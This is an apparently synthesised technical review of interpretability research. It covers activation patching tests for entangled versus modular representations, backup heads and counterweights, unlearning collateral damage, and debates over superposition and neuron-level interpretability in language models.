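A mixture that happens to favour sums will favour them in both versions, so the preference cancels in I. Merin divides I by N, the average share of whichever value the problem requires. This ratio never exceeded 0.19 in 420 simulated mixtures, which is below Merin's threshold of 0.30 for a positive result.

In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, the sum explained 0.006 of the variance on addition problems and the difference explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, the sum explained 0.001 and the difference 0.008. On average, the result the problem asked for explained 0.007 of the variance (N), which was 0.0045 more than the other result explained (I), so the ratio of I to N is about 0.64. The state follows the operation, but the signal is tiny, and swapping the state changed the written digit in only about 4% of pairs. In small transformers that Merin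 trained for the purpose, the variance test also gave positive results at positions where nothing used the value, so a positive result shows that a computed value is present but not that the model relies on it.

A computed sum is an interaction term, as is the gap between two months. The test helps to show whether such a term reflects a computation. A term that changes with the operation is a sign of one, but if the term stays the same when the operation changes, it looks more like a mixture of the inputs.

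### A hybrid answer that never appeared

In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, Zhang and Lu (2026) mainly study how models that accept images keep track of objects, but one of their tests uses only text. In the recipient prompt, a register starts at 10, is set to 2, and then gains 3, so the answer is 5. In the donor prompt, the register starts at 10, gains 2 to reach 12, and then loses 1, so the answer is 11. If a patch transfers the donor's intermediate value, the recipient's remaining step should add 3 to 12 and give 15. This is a good prediction because 15 differs from both answers and from the donor's intermediate value.

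Zhang and Lu patched 16 pairs of prompts in Qwen3.5-9B at three token positions and eight layers, which makes 384 patches. None gave the predicted answer. The model kept its original answer in 371 cases and changed it to something else in 13. On average, the log-probability of the original correct answer fell by 0.05, and that of the predicted answer rose by 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero.

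This is weak evidence of entanglement. The 384 patches reuse the same 16 pairs, so each layer and position was tested only 16 times. A patch that worked 17% of the time would still fail all 16 tests in about one experiment in twenty. Each patch also changed only one token's state at one layer. The instructions remained in the prompt, so the model could still recompute the answer at later tokens from "set to 2" and "add 3". Zhang and Lu therefore limit their negative result to single-token swaps. Copying states from a prompt that sets the register to 12 and then adds 3 would show whether any patch at these positions can produce 15.

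Zhang and Lu's experiments with images point to the same problem. The model correctly reported the starting number of objects in 100 of 160 sequences, but in 50 of those 100 it failed to work out the number after two changes. Stating the starting number in the prompt fixed all 50. But copying one token's state from those prompts, at the two most promising sites, fixed none of the 17 cases in their follow-up test. A sentence in the prompt can influence every later token at every layer, and a patch to one token at one layer does not reproduce that.

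One can check whether other positions hold the variable by replacing them all together, as Merin did in the arithmetic problems without written steps. The patch replaced the whole state, at every layer, of the five tokens between b's equation and the position where the model produces its answer. For pairs with the same answer but different k, this gave the hybrid answer in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the digit's own token. Those positions evidently don't carry b by itself. For pairs with different answers and the same k, the patch produced the donor's answer 8% of the time, so the positions may carry a weak trace of the result.

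### Backups and counterweights

Later components can also push the output back towards the recipient's answer. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 small in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between the layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this self-repair to the rescaling of activations between layers and part to a few neurons that normally oppose the removed component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that Rushing and Nanda doubted self-repair had a single mechanism.

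Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads matter in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their outputs from before the removal, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

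To find unidentified backups, Gong and colleagues remove each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and look for heads whose removal does more damage the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It worked much less well elsewhere, with an average correlation of only 0.12 between its ranking and the measured repair over twelve tests on several mechanisms.

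Ahmad and colleagues argue that no component switches on in response to damage. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for the given statement (λ = 1) to the value for a matching statement of the opposite kind (λ = −1). An ordinary patch is the case λ = −1. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

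E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the patched neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the signal even in an unpatched run. It opposes the signal less when the signal weakens, which looks like a repair. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions well at intermediate values, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved like this, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence from the larger models comes from one task and one token position.

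If they are right, some resistance to a patch is normal even for a modular code. A counterweight opposes the donor's signal after the swap just as it opposed the recipient's signal before. This makes the patch look weaker than the patched neurons' direct effect, but it doesn't favour the old answer in particular. The verdict task also shows that much of the information can take other routes. Fully swapping the main neurons reduced the models' lead for the correct verdict by 53–57% but did not reverse it on average, so their answers would often have stayed the same.

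Redundancy might hide modular parts altogether. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the next token from every layer. Disabling selected heads in this model had 5 to 23 times as much effect as in a matched model with ordinary training. The factor of 23 reflects a small absolute difference, between a change of 1.15 percentage points and one of 0.05. The extra training may also have created the separate parts instead of exposing ones that ordinary training hides.

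Researchers can adapt Gong and colleagues' test to a transfer experiment by inserting the donor's state while freezing the suspected backup heads at their outputs from the unpatched recipient run. If the hybrid answer then appears, the backups had been suppressing it. However, some of these heads may also read the request, and freezing those would block the transfer.

### A disturbed model

Some patches change the output just by disturbing the model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave models school maths questions. They copied single hidden states from runs where the model wrote out its reasoning into runs where the prompt asked only for the answer. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of questions correctly in the answer-only runs. For 99.5% of questions, at least one of the copied states led to the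 right answer.

That figure partly reflects the number of tries, because it allows a separate attempt for every token of the reasoning at about half the layers. When the researchers replaced the states from successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of these patches still led to the right answer, so those cases didn't require any information from the donor.

When a patch made the model write out full reasoning, the answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only a final answer. The question was still in the prompt, so many patches may have worked by making the model reason, without supplying any part of the solution. Another 10% to 14% of patches produced noise or no output, depending on where the copied token came in the reasoning. These outputs suggest that patching created a state later layers could not handle. This can also happen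 when the representation is modular, as the hidden pathways in subspace patching showed.

### When entanglement is the best explanation

An unchanged answer is the weakest evidence of entanglement, because backup components, copies of the information at other positions or a badly chosen layer could also explain it. A better test compares many patches at the same layer and position. If the representation is entangled, patches from donors that share the recipient's context should work, and patches from donors with the same request in other contexts should fail. The successful patches show that patching this site can change the answer despite any backups or copies elsewhere.

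The failures could still be due to the donor's context, which is copied along with the request. A difference patch removes that context, so if it also fails, the step itself probably differs between the contexts. However, the code for a finished answer would differ in the same way, because the answer depends on both the request and the context. The researcher therefore has to patch before the model works out the answer, and check this with a donor like the one in which Ann loves cod. Signals such as "second clause" need their own prompts, because they can have the same code everywhere and still pick out the wrong word.

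By this standard, neither the missing 15 nor Merin's low transfer rates show entanglement. The position-dependent mixture in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists is better evidence, but it shows only that a signal's strength depends on its surroundings. Christensen and colleagues provide a clearer case, in which an edit taken from Haskell made a model write Java in a style closer to Haskell. The edit was a difference between states within one language, so any constant effect of Haskell should have cancelled out. The change in the output was also predictable from the donor's language, which a backup head or a disturbed state would not explain.

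## Networks whose structure is known or controlled

Patched outputs are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance how a trained language model represents a variable. A researcher who designs the task knows its true parts, and one who controls the training can make some networks more entangled than others. Either way, the researcher can check a conclusion about modularity against something known. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network for matching shapes allowed this check for patching, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' small transformers with two rules allowed it for comparing circuits.

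The studies below control the structure in more ways. Their main results come from removing or changing weights, measuring the geometry of activations, or comparing how well networks learned and forgot, not from patching activations between runs. The results suggest which kinds of representation training tends to produce, and several of the networks would make good test cases for patching.

### Early tests with known parts

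Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a task that needs only one procedure for addition. They froze the weights and learned a mask that switched off as many as possible while keeping one of the sums correct. When they removed the weights that the first sum needed, a feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, but the first only 20% of the time. The network had evidently learned addition twice. Networks partly separated addition and multiplication when the two operations used the same inputs and outputs. They conclude that networks tend to specialise but not to reuse what they have learned, and note that two functions can use the same neurons through different weights. The two adders might therefore represent sums in the same way. One could test this by patching activations,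 but not by masking weights.

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into four tests. Five image networks had to support the use of 18 invented words, each naming one combination of layout, shape and edge. For example, "dax" means smooth ovals arranged horizontally.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
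| Grounded | The word depends on the right visible attributes | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Reusable | A probe for an attribute works in combinations it was not trained on | Mostly passed, with about 75% accuracy after the least varied training |
| Modular | Removing one attribute from the activations leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | Removing an attribute makes words that differ only in that attribute indistinguishable | Failed in all five networks |

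The attributes had readable, reusable codes, but the classifier that chose the word did not depend on them in the expected way. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may also have a code for each whole combination of attributes. Alternatively, the removal may have been too weak, since it deleted only the most prominent direction for each attribute, although deleting more directions damaged all the attributes. Patching could have tested this differently, by swapping the shape directions between a "dax" and a "blick", which differs only in having rectangles, and checking whether the words switched too.

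### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same outputs can be very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so a single image shows its output for every input. Each neuron's activations across all pixels also form an image.

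One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to mutate further, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in standard layers without changing what it computes. To make the second network, they trained the same layers from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The three pictures were a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the trained networks' versions look the same as the originals.

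In the evolved skull network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers and persist, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves of the face don't match until the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the copy distort the whole image.

Kumar and colleagues call the representation in the trained copies a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network uses several mechanisms where one would do, such as one for each side of the skull. "Entangled" means that functions which should be independent interfere with each other, as when changing the colour of the apple's background also changes its stem. Fracture is closer than entanglement to a context-dependent code.

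An orderly code could look disorderly if it were spread across neurons. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's activations along their main directions of variation, which made them only slightly more orderly. Changing weights in random directions also distorted the trained network's skull but not the evolved network's. However, the comparison relies on visual inspection, without a numerical measure of fracture. The weight test also favours the evolved networks, because Picbreeder produced each generation by mutating earlier pictures. Visitors would tend to keep lineages in which random changes gave recognisable results, whereas gradient descent rewarded only the final image.

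*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that interventions can distinguish representations that agree on every ordinary output. Patching would be one such intervention here, since the network computes each pixel in a separate run. A researcher could copy the activations of some of a layer's neurons from the run for a pixel on the left into the run for its mirror image on the right. The colour should hardly change if the network uses one code for both sides, but it often would if the network uses separate codes. Copying the whole layer would be uninformative, because the later layers would then compute the left pixel's colour in either case.

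These pictures are limited evidence about language models, because each network reproduced only one image and saw every pixel during training, so it never needed a code that would work on anything new. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry, and that other architectures might help. Their tests of language models looked only at outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they note that it might still have separate mechanisms that now all work, which outputs alone can't rule out. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a sequence, but it failed in all three trials to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues also cite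 research on the internals of language models, which found that they often do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules instead of one general method. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama instead suggest a shared mechanism for at least months, weekdays and hours.

### Counting dimensions

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with data whose hidden parts they had designed. They ran five random processes in parallel. At every step, each process emitted a symbol, and a single token represented the combination of all five. There were 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens, and nothing about a token showed that it combined five symbols.

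To predict the next token, a network must estimate the hidden states of the processes from the tokens so far. If a process has three possible states, two numbers are enough to describe their probabilities, because the three must sum to 1. A network can track each process separately, which Shai and colleagues call a factored representation, or track every combination of states, which they call a joint one. For N processes with d₁, d₂, … , d_N states, the number of dimensions is

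factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1

| Processes | Factored | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Two with two states each | 2 | 3 |
| Two with three states each | 4 | 8 |
| Three with three states each | 6 | 26 |
| Five with three states each | 10 | 242 |

Two of the five processes in the experiment have no finite list of states, but they also take two numbers each, so the last row still applies.

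The factored code loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens so far. Suppose processes A and B each have two states, and A is in its first state with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6. The four combinations then have probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, which are products of the separate probabilities. But if A and B are always in the same state, and both states are equally likely, the true probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The factored code would give each combination 0.25 and lose the information that the two states always match.

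Only the factored code is modular. Raising A's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the activation in the factored code by the same vector whatever B's probability is. In the joint code, the same change raises the probability of the first combination by 0.06 if B's probability is 0.6, but by 0.02 if it is 0.2. The joint code therefore has an interaction term even when the processes are independent.

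Transformers trained on the five independent processes used the factored code. Covering 95% of the variation in the residual stream took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end. A joint code would have needed about 135. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but Shai and colleagues got similar results with 480. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14 when counted separately and spanned 12 together. The result held when each process depended on the symbols emitted by earlier ones, because the tokens reveal those symbols.

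Shai and colleagues then made a factored code less accurate by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes and a random one about none, but the two can't be told apart with certainty. The best estimates for the five processes therefore become correlated, and a factored code can no longer represent them exactly. Even when half the tokens were random, the transformers' representations initially settled at about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly gained dimensions and the transformers' predictions improved.

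Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. A simpler explanation is that separate estimates provide most of the available accuracy, so training finds them first. The 95% threshold could also miss a small interaction term in the remaining 5% of the variation, and such a term can still affect the output. The evidence comes from regression and counting dimensions. A patch that swapped only the directions for one process would be a strong additional test, because the theory predicts the exact probability of every token after the swap.

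### One vocabulary copied eight times

The five processes always ran together, so the network received their symbols in many combinations. A shared code may be harder to learn for content that appears in separate forms. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, call it "compartmentalization" when a model treats several presentations of the same thing as partly or wholly distinct. At worst, the model learns a parallel copy for each presentation.

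They built an extreme case by copying a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens up to eight times. "Apple" has a different number in each copy, and an ordinary training text uses only one copy, as if the same English were written in up to eight unrelated ciphers. A model could treat all the copies as one language, but training did little to encourage this. Shai and colleagues also numbered their tokens arbitrarily, but tokens that shared a part occurred in the same sequences. The copies of "apple" never share a neighbouring token, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

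A model with 42 million parameters took 5.0 times as many training steps to reach the same prediction error with eight copies of the vocabulary as with one. If the copies shared nothing, one might expect a factor of about eight, so they may not have been completely separate. Final error also rose with the number of copies, in models from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. When Howe and Wingate gave all copies of a token the same starting vector, the model learned as efficiently as with a single vocabulary, so the architecture did not prevent sharing.

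Howe and Wingate also tried adding "translation" data, in which the same text appears in two copies of the vocabulary. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but in most settings this barely improved their predictions on ordinary text. With eight copies of the vocabulary, the translation data did help once there was enough of it, which in the largest model meant half the training data. Howe and Wingate don't know why having more copies made sharing easier. A model can translate by matching tokens one by one without using a common code for anything else, so behavioural evidence such as accurate translation can mislead about whether representations are shared.

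A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee shared representations either. In another experiment, models with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people, from biographies alone or from biographies and question-answer pairs.

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

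The models trained on both formats answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the facts were available in one format and mostly missing from the other. Howe and Wingate attribute this to competition for limited capacity, which was worse when the formats shared a vocabulary.

Most of Howe and Wingate's other results come from single training runs of small models, and the copied vocabularies lack the names, numerals and mixed-language pages that connect real languages. Their study is therefore compatible with Dumas and colleagues' evidence that larger models share concepts between languages. Howe and Wingate measured prediction error and the similarity of activations, but did not patch activations. Their models would suit a transfer experiment well, because the hybrid answer would clearly be the donor's word in the recipient's copy of the vocabulary. The model with identical starting vectors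 could serve as a positive control.

### Varying entanglement before unlearning

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget one subject and keep the rest. If entanglement matters in practice, it should make this harder. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that unlearning is harder when the model's activations for the examples to forget overlap more with those for the examples to keep. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image generators, where erasing "horse" damaged "dog" more than the less entangled "castle". But these comparisons involve different data or concepts, which may also differ in ways other than entanglement.

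In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During one phase of training, biology articles could change only these weights, which were switched off for a tenth of the other articles. This phase took up between 0% and 100% of training, depending on the model. The longer it lasted, the further apart the final-layer activations for biology and other articles were, by three measures.

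Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. They compared the damage to non-biology knowledge when the models' prediction error on biology had risen by the same amount.

| Method | How it removes biology | Damage in the most entangled model relative to the most disentangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to predict biology text worse | About 4 times |
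| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations on biology text in random directions | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times |

The 1.3 figure is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Representation misdirection did very little damage to any of the models, and one of the more entangled models did about as well as the most disentangled ones. The clearest evidence therefore comes from gradient ascent, which also did about four times as much damage to related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, in the most entangled model.

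Wybitul and colleagues caution that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. It may well have changed where knowledge is stored, since the method was designed to concentrate knowledge in chosen weights. Concentrated knowledge might be easier to remove regardless of how the model represents it.

In this study, "entanglement" also means overlap between the activations for two subjects, rather than a code that depends on its context. A model that learned English grammar twice, once for biology and once for everything else, could count as highly disentangled by these measures. Unlearning might remove biology from it cleanly, even though its code for singular and plural would not be modular. Patching that code between biology articles and other articles in all six models would show whether such duplication explains the cleaner unlearning.

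## Reading neurons, weights and word representations directly

Most of the experiments so far did not require knowing what individual neurons do. If researchers could interpret a network's individual neurons and weights, they might see directly whether it represents a variable the same way in every context or differently in each. In the autumn of 2026, several studies challenged the view that this is impractical. Many researchers had held that view for several years because they expected superposition to leave each neuron with a mixture of unrelated features.

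### The case for superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The toy models of 2022 offered an explanation for such neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny network that had to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, so it shared neurons between features. This shows what a network can do when it has more features than neurons, but the link to real networks was indirect. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes the 2022 paper as saying that the best validation of the toy models was whether their predictions fitted what researchers observed about polysemantic neurons, so the argument is weaker if those neurons have another explanation.

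Anthropic (2023) concluded from a small one-layer model that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

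There is plenty of evidence that networks represent some things as directions. The early success of sparse autoencoders encouraged the strong feature hypothesis, which goes further. It holds that these directions are the units of all of a network's computation and that each has a single meaning, so a complete list of them would explain the network.

One objection to labelling single directions is that some codes, such as the circle of months, need more than one. Another is that a system can do something without representing it explicitly. For example, a chess program can rank moves by searching ahead without containing a rule for what makes a move good. A third is that a direction active whenever a text mentions a city stands for "city" only because of how later components use it, so a list of labels would leave the most important part, that use, unexplained. This is a reason to patch a direction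 as well as label it.

### A second look at the polysemantic neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence, some of which Cammarata helped to produce. The new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review). In another famous circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the kind.

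The main new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata judges 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated features.

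This is good evidence that a network doesn't need arbitrary mixtures to do the task. It is less direct evidence about the original network, since a new architecture may learn different representations. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. They seemed to expand into neighbouring concepts, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

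Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job, for example whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata thinks little depends on the second choice, but it matters more for the question of modular codes, because the patches between languages were meant to test whether two languages share a code.

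The critics quoted in *Media Monitor* were mostly unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to does not explain how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

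Older evidence against neurons as the unit of explanation also comes from AlexNet, another early image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations (their main directions of variation) and finds that the neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. But principal components are a rotation of the neurons, so the result suggests that AlexNet spreads its codes over several neurons, which doesn't require superposition.

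### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested these ideas on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The study first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every run, which raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%.

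They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that activate the neuron. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

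The 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because random text seldom mentions Colorado and even a rough description is enough to recognise a neuron for it. Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would be a harder test. The simulation is better evidence because it tests whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model's computation. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

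inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token still rises, because the models grow faster than the share falls:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
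|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% also leaves out one expert in each layer, which processes every token and which the test left unchanged. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

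These results limit how much a person could read, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one word. They don't show that the neurons are mixtures. inneratom-ai planned a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that Goodfire's findings depend on the texts it used. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on these inputs, just as a transfer rate applies only to the contexts in the experiment.

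### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of neurons concern what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what they contribute. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, w, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × w

Context determines the size and sign of a neuron's contribution but not the line along which it points. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John, but its output has a single function.

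To interpret the vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how much each of a function's outputs changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. The lens averages many Jacobians to estimate which words a direction in the residual stream stands for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens can be noisy because some token positions distort the average, and they present an improved version.

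The researchers therefore tested their readings by intervening. Switching a neuron off removes its vector from the stream, so if the neuron contributes "John", the model's preference for that word should weaken. They found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own code, the output should have meant something different, or nothing, when added at another layer.

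The result about layers is evidence that the code in the residual stream is stable across layers, but the code could still vary with the prompt. It is easy to read too much into the 1%, because the words "at once" exclude any neuron that contributes one concept in some prompts and an unrelated concept in others.

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they steered models with neurons' output vectors about as well as trained methods did. Steering adds a vector in prompts where the neuron might not have fired otherwise, so its success is some evidence that later layers respond to the vector in a range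 of contexts.

### Connections that are there in every context

Even if neurons are readable, the residual stream through which they pass information may hold features in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors thinks the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

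A crowded residual stream affects how weights can be read. Weights are attractive to read because, unlike activations, they are the same in every context. In August 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examined a one-layer transformer trained by Anthropic. The researchers replaced its MLP with an imitation made of more readable features, then multiplied out the weights along every path to get "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of each token, position or feature on each other feature or output. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections, all of which passed through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions in the original model.

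Some of these connections make no sense. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E", but the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This is an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that presumably exists only because so many connections share the stream. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it. Although "E" ranks first in no single path, it is the only continuation that all the paths promote to some extent.

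The researchers measured helpfulness by the change in loss when they removed a weight, and effectiveness by

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of a under p

where a lists the weight's effects on the logits and p the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose that a weight raises one token's logit by 1 and nothing else. If that token has probability q, the variance is q(1 − q). The effectiveness is then 0.125 at a probability of one half, but only 0.0005 at one in a thousand. The same weight can therefore be 250 times as effective in one context as in another.

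A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was helpful or harmful, as both kinds occurred across the whole range of sizes. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but more helpful weights remained than the original model had parameters. The model is tiny and has a single layer, so these proportions may not hold for larger models.

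The overridden weights could cause strange outputs in patching experiments. In an ordinary run, the paths that promote "E" suppress "utions". A patch that replaces some of the activations along those paths with activations from another prompt might remove that suppression. The output would then look like a failure of transfer, even though the donor's code was intact.

### The same word as noun and verb

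Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction term for real words in *Everyone Was Right*. Many English words, such as "walk", can be a noun or a verb. If the code for grammatical class is modular, turning a noun into a verb should move the activation by the same vector for every word. For each word that occurs at least ten times in each class, they averaged the activations in each class and split the averages into a part for the word, a part for the class and an interaction. They did the same for nouns as subjects and as objects. The table gives the range over six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

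| Classes | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb (78 words) | 65.7–84.6% | 3.9–7.8% | 9.6–24.5% |
| Subject or object (49 words) | 82.8–90.4% | 5.0–9.8% | 4.5–9.4% |

These shares exclude variation specific to a single occurrence, which made up 56–72% of the total. The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew from layer to layer.

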